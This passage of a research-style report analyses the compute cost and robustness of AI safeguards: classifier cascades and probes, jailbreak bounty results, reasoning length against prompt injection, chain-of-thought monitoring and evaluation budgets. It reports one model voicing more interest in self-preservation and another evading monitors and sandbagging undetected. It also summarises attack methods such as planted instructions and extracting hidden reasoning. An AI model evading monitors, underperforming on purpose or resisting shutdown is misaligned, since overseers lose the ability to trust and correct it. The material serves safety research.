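The next change was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the first classifier can have a high false-positive rate.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from Anthropic, give the cost per exchange as

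$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the fraction of harmless exchanges that reach the second. (They ignore harmful exchanges as a negligible share of real traffic.) In the 2026 cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With $c_2$ set to 1,

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

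The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total (0.333/0.433), which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

They also report that the whole new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a new second-stage classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Haiku 3.5, which alone was three times cheaper. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts. Rounding in the published costs may explain part of the gap.

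Every exchange goes through the first stage, so the cost can't fall below $c_1$, however few exchanges reach the second. Even if the first classifier had escalated nothing, this cascade would have cost a third as much as the second classifier alone, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

In a cascade, an attacker who gets past the weak first stage never faces the strong one, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out. A single classifier doesn't have this weakness, and average accuracy on stored examples may not reveal it.

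### Reusing the model's own computation

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Normally the model uses them to produce the next token and nobody looks at them again. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks so far:

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

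Here $a_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that training sets.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. At two operations per parameter, a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

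Without smoothing, a probe's scores are erratic, and one spike could cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average afterwards. They also weighted training toward the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe wouldn't be penalized for treating the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmless.

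On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testers, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The two together did better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. The testers had written their attacks against other systems, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against people trying to fool it.

The final system uses the probe as the first stage. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

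$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. With $c_1$ close to zero, the cost is about 0.055 of the second classifier's, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues report roughly eightfold. (They also mention a 100-fold saving over the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but that comes from the stored exchanges. Escalating 5.5% of traffic gives about 18-fold.)

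Escalated exchanges now account for almost all the remaining overhead, so doubling the escalation rate would nearly double it. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a company serving chemists or biologists might have noticeably higher overhead than average.

The same users would be more likely to wait. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a two-stage check delays only the small share of inputs that reach the second stage. With 5.5% of exchanges escalated, that delay would raise tail latency without changing the median.

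A developer has to train a new probe for each model it protects, because the probe depends on that model's activations. A customer who uses another developer's model through an API usually can't see its activations, so they can't add a probe.

### What the 3.5% is a percentage of

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows:

| System | Compute relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
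|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the old safeguard and not to the model. Where the old classifiers cost $100, the new system costs $3.50. To get the overhead on the unguarded model, it has to be multiplied by the old safeguard's own overhead. Taking the 23.7% from 2025 gives

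$$0.035 \times 23.7\% \approx 0.8\%$$

In its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to compute if it were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The agreement is reassuring, but the 23.7% figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the older design in the 2026 comparison used a smaller output classifier than the original.

If the new system adds 1% to Opus 4.0's compute and uses 3.5% as much compute as the old one, the old one would have added about 29%. Since "roughly 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the old system could have added about 14% to 43%. Anthropic gave no figure to check this against when it launched Opus 4 with the old system. The accompanying report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says that testing before the launch suggested "only moderate compute overhead".

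The 1% overhead wouldn't apply to every model, because a classifier of the same size adds a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute. Opus 4.0's list prices were five times those of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used for the month-long trial. If compute is proportional to price and the traffic is similar, the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 could be closer to 5%.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which means the baseline is the 0.38% from 2025. But that 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues recorded for the older design on production traffic, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. Refusal rates depend on how much the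 rules cover, too. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Is the cheapest system also the most robust?

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but the ranking is based on only 21 high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found across all four systems. If this ranking holds, Anthropic cut the cost and improved the protection at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

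A 95% Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a small count. For these counts, the exact intervals are:

| System | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities | Queries | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
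| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, and each includes 0.015. Systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so comparing the older design and the final system directly is useful. If the two were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the final system. One more vulnerability in the final system would have doubled its rate to 0.010, higher than the rates for both the exchange classifier and the cascade.

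The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven in favour of the three systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but pooling the three systems after seeing the results makes it less convincing.

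These calculations wrongly treat the queries as independent. A tester typically sends many variations of one idea, and someone who finds one successful jailbreak may well find another like it. The intervals therefore understate the real uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues also counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes, so the classifier under test partly determines how many queries are in the denominator.

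The tests also differed in other ways. Switching the guarded model could affect how easily testers got detailed answers, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions. Some of these changes would make discoveries more likely and others less likely, so even the direction of the bias is unclear.

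No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the cascade-protected model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The reduction in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness. It depends on Anthropic's own accounting, but most of it follows from the escalation rate and the relative sizes of the classifiers, and it would remain large even with substantial errors. If the probe had escalated 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the final system would still have used about a fourteenth as much compute as the older design.

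## Longer reasoning as a safety measure

Anthropic's classifiers run beside the model that answers the user. With a reasoning model, an operator can instead leave everything else unchanged and let the model reason for longer before it answers, often by changing a single setting. The only overhead is the extra reasoning tokens.

Extra reasoning could make a model safer by helping it work out whether a policy covers a request, or recognize that a document contains instructions the user never gave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reasoning with helping models follow OpenAI's policies and resist attempts to get around them. A second model, called a monitor, can also read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A model could provide one benefit without the other, for example by reasoning its way to safer answers without leaving anything useful for a monitor.

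### OpenAI's tests on o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks. They varied how much the models reasoned and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the malicious text or the number of attempts, and recorded how often the attack succeeded.

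Most of the tasks had an indisputable right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text where the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. Attackers with more resources succeeded more often. When attacker resources were held fixed, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer.

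Requests for harmful information were the main exception. An attacking program rewrote each request after every failure, for up to 25 attempts, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to their grader, which compared the answer with the original request even though the program had typically removed the harmful intent, leaving a question the model's policy allowed it to answer. That seems plausible, and it also suggests a limit to the approach, because longer reasoning can't settle a case that the policy leaves open. Robustness did rise almost steadily with compute against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

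Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers continued until they had 20 working prompts per level. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

At level 1, the lowest, the testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack, and at level 5 they needed 22.6. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts and are hard to tell apart. If every attempt at a given level has the same chance of success, the standard error of an average based on 20 successes is a little over a fifth of that average.

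Prompts from other levels worked 36% of the time at level 1 and 30% at level 2, but only about 20% at the top three. This transfer test somewhat favours the high levels, because the prompts tested at level 1 had all worked against stronger settings, while those tested at level 5 had all worked against weaker ones. The levels are identified only by number, without token counts, so an operator can't work out from these results how many more tokens the improvement requires.

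In some cases, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted a slightly complicated wrong answer, such as seven times the correct one, the success rate rose with compute before falling. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needs a certain amount of reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Operators can watch for this because the token count drops.

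Unusually long responses are the most awkward exception. At every setting but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues describe the model as stuck in unproductive loops in these cases. Raising the setting helps on average, but a very long chain of reasoning is not evidence that the model reasoned carefully. These long responses also make up the tail latency.

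### When the attacker can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning with budget forcing, a technique from *s1* (2025). When the model reaches its budget, the software ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer. If the model stops early, the software adds "Wait" so that the model continues reasoning.

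The results resembled OpenAI's, including the exception for harmful requests. These are examples of the share of cases each model handled safely:

| Test | Model | 100 reasoning tokens | 16,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions planted in the input | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keeping a secret contained in the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

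In the first two tests, the prompt stated the rule, and Wu and colleagues think the extra tokens helped the models recognize and apply it.

The improvement took 160 times as many reasoning tokens, an increase from 100 to 16,000. At the 28 milliseconds per token of the Mistral tests described earlier, 16,000 tokens would take about seven and a half minutes. The 100-token baseline is also artificially low, because nobody would deploy a model trained to reason at length and then cut it off that early. Part of the gain is probably the return of performance lost to the cutoff. For an operator, the useful baseline is the model's reasoning length without an imposed limit.

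All this assumes that the attacker sees only the final answer. Many open models and some commercial services show the reasoning too. Wu and colleagues argue that longer reasoning then increases the risk. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, the probability that $L$ tokens reveal something is at least

$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in ten thousand, the risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The argument depends on $p$ never falling to zero. Once a model's reasoning has reached a refusal, it might be unlikely to mention the harmful material again, in which case the risk would level off.

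Wu and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for malicious content, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' robustness dropped by 20% to 40%. The result for planted instructions matters less than it seems, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who plants instructions usually wants to change what the model does in the end. But a leaked secret or a set of dangerous instructions is harmful even if it appears only in the reasoning.

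Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely. Some models can call tools while they reason, so a planted instruction could take effect before the final answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models in this test had no real tools, only a prompt telling them how to request one, so the result is weak evidence about commercial agents. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. Participants in one competition extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

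### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one, the model has to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant mathematics. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

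These tasks were designed to produce failures, and no such decline appeared on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The tasks therefore don't show how often longer reasoning hurts performance in ordinary use. They are still relevant to safety, because an agent that reads web pages and files will constantly encounter irrelevant material, some of which an attacker may have written.

Gema and colleagues also asked models about attitudes that would be worrying in an AI system. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer. A model's answers to such questions are indirect evidence of how it would act, but a safety test run only at a short reasoning setting would have missed the change.

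The study varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide the length, drew five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five pieces of irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy in the natural version fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. The controlled version showed no such pattern for R1.

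A natural comparison, between a model's own longer and shorter attempts, can't establish that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already struggling. On a set of logic puzzles, o3-mini improved when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning but did worse on its own longer attempts. The first result, which is controlled, is the appropriate one for choosing a reasoning setting, while the natural one is more relevant to deciding when to stop a long response or send it for review. OpenAI's finding about the longest 5% of cases also comes from a natural comparison, so it is compatible with a benefit from raising the setting.

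*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies so much between models because extra compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. It also reports that extra compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust. If that is right, an operator with a weakly defended model would gain little from paying for longer reasoning, and might do better to train the model on attacks first.

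### Reasoning as evidence for a monitor

The other possible benefit doesn't require the answer to improve at all. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, is about how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task or flattering the user. "Chain of thought" is another name for the written reasoning. The score is called g-mean²:

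$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, even though flagging nothing would be 99% accurate if only 1% of cases involved misbehaviour. Random flagging scores 0.25 at best.

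The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, which makes it good for comparing models, but an operator also needs to know how many false alarms to expect. If one case in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the monitor that scores 0.81 raises about 100 false alarms for every real case it catches, and somebody has to review them.

Over 13 evaluations, OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Spending more compute on the monitor also helped, and each increase in its reasoning effort brought a larger improvement when it could read the other model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a proposed framework for what developers should publish, includes the comparison with action-only monitoring as one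 of its indicators and treats a shrinking gap between the two as a warning sign. The gap also matters for cost, since an operator who gets the same result from the actions alone doesn't need to pay for a monitor to read thousands of reasoning tokens.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest with up to about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability, as measured by the average pass rate on difficult mathematics, science and programming tests. When a smaller model reasoned at length and a large one reasoned briefly to reach about the same pass rate, the smaller one was generally easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a large model does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work in its activations, which the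 monitor can't read.

The smaller model at high effort is about as capable as the large model at low effort, but it uses more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax, a special case of the alignment tax. It uses the same term for the small loss of capability that results if the operator would otherwise have spent that extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model.

As an invented example of the first kind of tax, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion parameters needs 10,000 tokens to do equally well. At two operations per parameter per token, the large model uses 200 trillion operations and the small one 400 trillion, a tax of 100%. The monitor also has to read the reasoning. If it has 20 billion parameters, it uses 40 trillion operations to read the large model's reasoning and 400 trillion to read the small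 model's. The totals are then 240 trillion and 800 trillion, a tax of 233%.

The user would also wait longer unless the small model were ten times as fast per token. OpenAI left wall-clock time out of its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and one of them was noticeably off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests resembled the tasks the models had trained on, so the trade-off could be different on other tasks.

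Follow-up questions may improve monitorability with less compute than longer reasoning. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. Giving the monitor the reply without its reasoning helped less. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. An operator could reserve follow-up questions for suspicious cases, much as Anthropic's cascade reserves its more compute-intensive classifier for them.

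Newer models' reasoning may also reveal less to monitors for the same number of tokens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

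Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the main reason for Astra's lower monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Astra was therefore usually harder to monitor even when outputs of equal length were compared.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came from a monitor that relies on the reasoning, some of the drop could reflect Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but the overview doesn't give a figure.

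### Separating the method from the tokens

Comparing the two models at equal length can rule out length as the explanation for a difference in safety. New safety methods need the same comparison, because many of them also make a model write more. GuardReasoner, the guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, generates about 15 times as many tokens as the plain guard its developers compared it with. If such a system catches more harmful text, the improvement could come from the new training or from the extra tokens.

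A compute-matched comparison gives both configurations the same amount of compute. It is most informative when the evaluator tests the old and new methods at two levels each. Suppose a new method doubles the tokens per request, and the attack success rates are:

| | 1,000 tokens per request | 2,000 tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20% | 12% |
| New method | 17% | 9% |

A paper that compared only the old method at 1,000 tokens with the new one at 2,000 would report a drop from 20% to 9%, or 11 points. The extra tokens alone account for 8 of those points. The new method adds 3 points at either token level. An operator could get most of the benefit by keeping the old method and raising the reasoning setting.

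The split isn't always this clean. If the new method scored 20% at 1,000 tokens instead of 17%, it would contribute nothing at the low level and 3 points at the high level. Its contribution would then depend on the number of tokens, because the method only works when the model has enough of them to use it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests that such interactions may be common, with robustness training and reasoning each making the other more valuable. Readers can't detect an interaction from only two cells of the table.

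To fill in the fourth cell, the old method at high compute, the evaluator must decide how the old method should use the extra tokens. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways to use compute when answering, including more samples, longer reasoning, deeper search, rounds of verification and tool calls. Appending "Wait" until the token budget runs out is easy but may waste the tokens. If the old method could use them to check its own answer, the evaluator should test that version too, or the new method will only have beaten a weak baseline.

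The evaluator also has to check that the two methods used matching compute, since equal caps don't guarantee it. *s1* uses a measure called control, the share of test runs whose compute stays within the intended range. Refusals need separate averages here too. If the two methods use models of different sizes, the evaluator has to match operations instead of tokens.

Matching makes the difference smaller and therefore harder to detect. An evaluator needs about 160 attacks per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the matched difference, from 12% to 9%, takes about 1,600.

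## How compute budgets change the risk a test finds

Companies and governments also test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. Failure in these tests is reassuring, but a model can fail simply because it ran out of tokens. A small token budget saves money but can make the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI uses for testing, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have correctly recorded every attempt as a failure.

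A single run with a large budget is affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. But success rates in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

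### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

In June 2026, AISI researchers published the broadest test of this effect so far. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark included all 12:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Models | Token cap per run |
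|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Carry out jobs on a command line | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software projects | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Respond to health conversations | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many fields | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
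| Cyber CTFs | Solve separate hacking exercises | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step network attack | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

Only the two cyber benchmarks directly test a dangerous capability, and McFadyen and colleagues took those results from earlier AISI tests with a very similar set-up. In the controlled part of the study, they tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series on the other five benchmarks.

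Besides raising the caps, the researchers used two simple techniques to help models use the extra tokens. The first was context compaction, in which the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. This let it continue past the limit on how much text it can read at once. The second was repeated submission, which let a model submit up to 999 answers in a run. The software ended the run if a separate judge model found that three or more consecutive answers meant the same thing.

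Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it, except in the cyber tests, which had five runs per task, all with feedback. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved each submission. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run.

### Reading a curve of success against tokens

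For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded whether the model ever submitted a correct answer, and how many tokens it had used by then. This gives a curve of the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count $t$:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_i$ is the token count at which it succeeds. The term $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 once $t$ reaches $\kappa_i$ and 0 before.

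Suppose a model attempts a task five times with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 9 million tokens, and the other two reach the cap without a solution. The score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. With a cap of 20 million, one or both of the unfinished runs might have succeeded, which would raise the score to 80% or 100%. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

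AISI found that the compute an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take to do it, at least in cybersecurity and software engineering. A fixed compute cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the multi-stage attacks that a safety evaluator has most reason to worry about.

To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget, where $y$ is the score in percentage points:

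$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

A curve counted as flat if its success rate rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a strict test, because it allows a gain of only 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 71 cyber tasks and five runs each, two successes in that doubling among the 355 runs are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath's 12 tasks, one is enough. Since the label "still rising" can depend on so few runs, the size of the gain is worth checking too.

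### How much the typical budget missed

McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at their caps with the scores the same runs had reached at typical published budgets. The gains are averages over six models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, which the study doesn't do:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
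|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

When the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench. The budget cap for TerminalBench was only 1.4 times the upper end of the typical range, which left hardly any room to see a gain, and the TerminalBench score was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's.

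The reported gain depends heavily on the starting token budget. TerminalBench publishes its limits in minutes, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to tokens by checking how many their own runs had used by that time. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, although the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI's July post starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks by 10 million. A reader who saw only the 1.3 points would get a very different impression of the same experiment from one who saw only the 25%.

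The FrontierMath gain is also less certain than it looks because it is based on only 12 tasks. Each task counts for 8.3 points, so the models gained about one and a half tasks on average.

### Where the curves flattened

All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the cyber exercises at 50 million and three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have run out of steps it could complete, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of them. Only the Sonnet 4.5 plateau would be reassuring, because it suggests a limit on what the model can do.

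On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) flattened early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's score flattened before the typical budget of 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six flattened below 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model's score flattened within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens.

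The way runs ended helps to interpret the flat curves. Without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up their budget. On the other four main benchmarks at most 8% did, and the software stopped the rest because the model kept submitting the same answer. A higher cap alone would have changed little for those runs, but a different prompt or better tools might have made a difference. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve describes their set-up and doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit.

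### Well-funded and poorly funded users

Test results at high compute budgets estimate what a well-resourced group could achieve with a model, and results at low budgets estimate what someone with little money could. Both matter for misuse. If a model succeeds only after 50 million tokens, fewer people can afford to repeat the attempt many times, although that protection weakens as token prices fall.

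Irregular has proposed a measure that combines the two, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a hypothetical model has the following results:

| Token cap | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.50 | 1% | $50 |
| 10 million | $2.50 | 20% | $12.50 |
| 50 million | $10.00 | 30% | $33 |

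The cost per success falls and then rises, as AISI and Irregular observed on difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point when they choose a budget. An economical attacker would probably stop there, but it is a poor place for a safety test to stop, because in this example the test would miss a third of the success rate available to an attacker who can pay more.

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast the risk is growing. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Older models gained less, so the trend over the past year's releases is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked progress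 with the smaller budget would underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

### What the study leaves uncertain

Telling a model whether each answer was right gives it more feedback than many real users would have. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but someone who asks a model for an untested laboratory procedure gets no such signal.

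Scoring is generous even in the condition without feedback, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct. A user who receives a dozen different answers and can't tell which is right gains less than the score suggests. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The curve can therefore overstate what an unskilled user would get from a model, even when it understates what the model could do with better tools.

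Splitting the budget across separate attempts also changes the result. With the same total number of tokens, ten short runs solved 60.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam tasks, while a single long run solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath the difference was 2.8 points, and some of the newest models did worse with ten runs. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

The token counts include everything the tested model read and wrote but exclude tokens used by the judge models. Excluding them is right when a judge only grades the final result, but on Humanity's Last Exam the feedback came from a judge with access to the correct answer. A real user would have to pay for checking and might not be able to get checking that good.

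The tests use a sample of at most 100 tasks per benchmark, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones. The 12 FrontierMath tasks come from its public set, which newer models may have seen in training. The Last Ones is a single scenario.

### The attacker's effort as a measure of robustness

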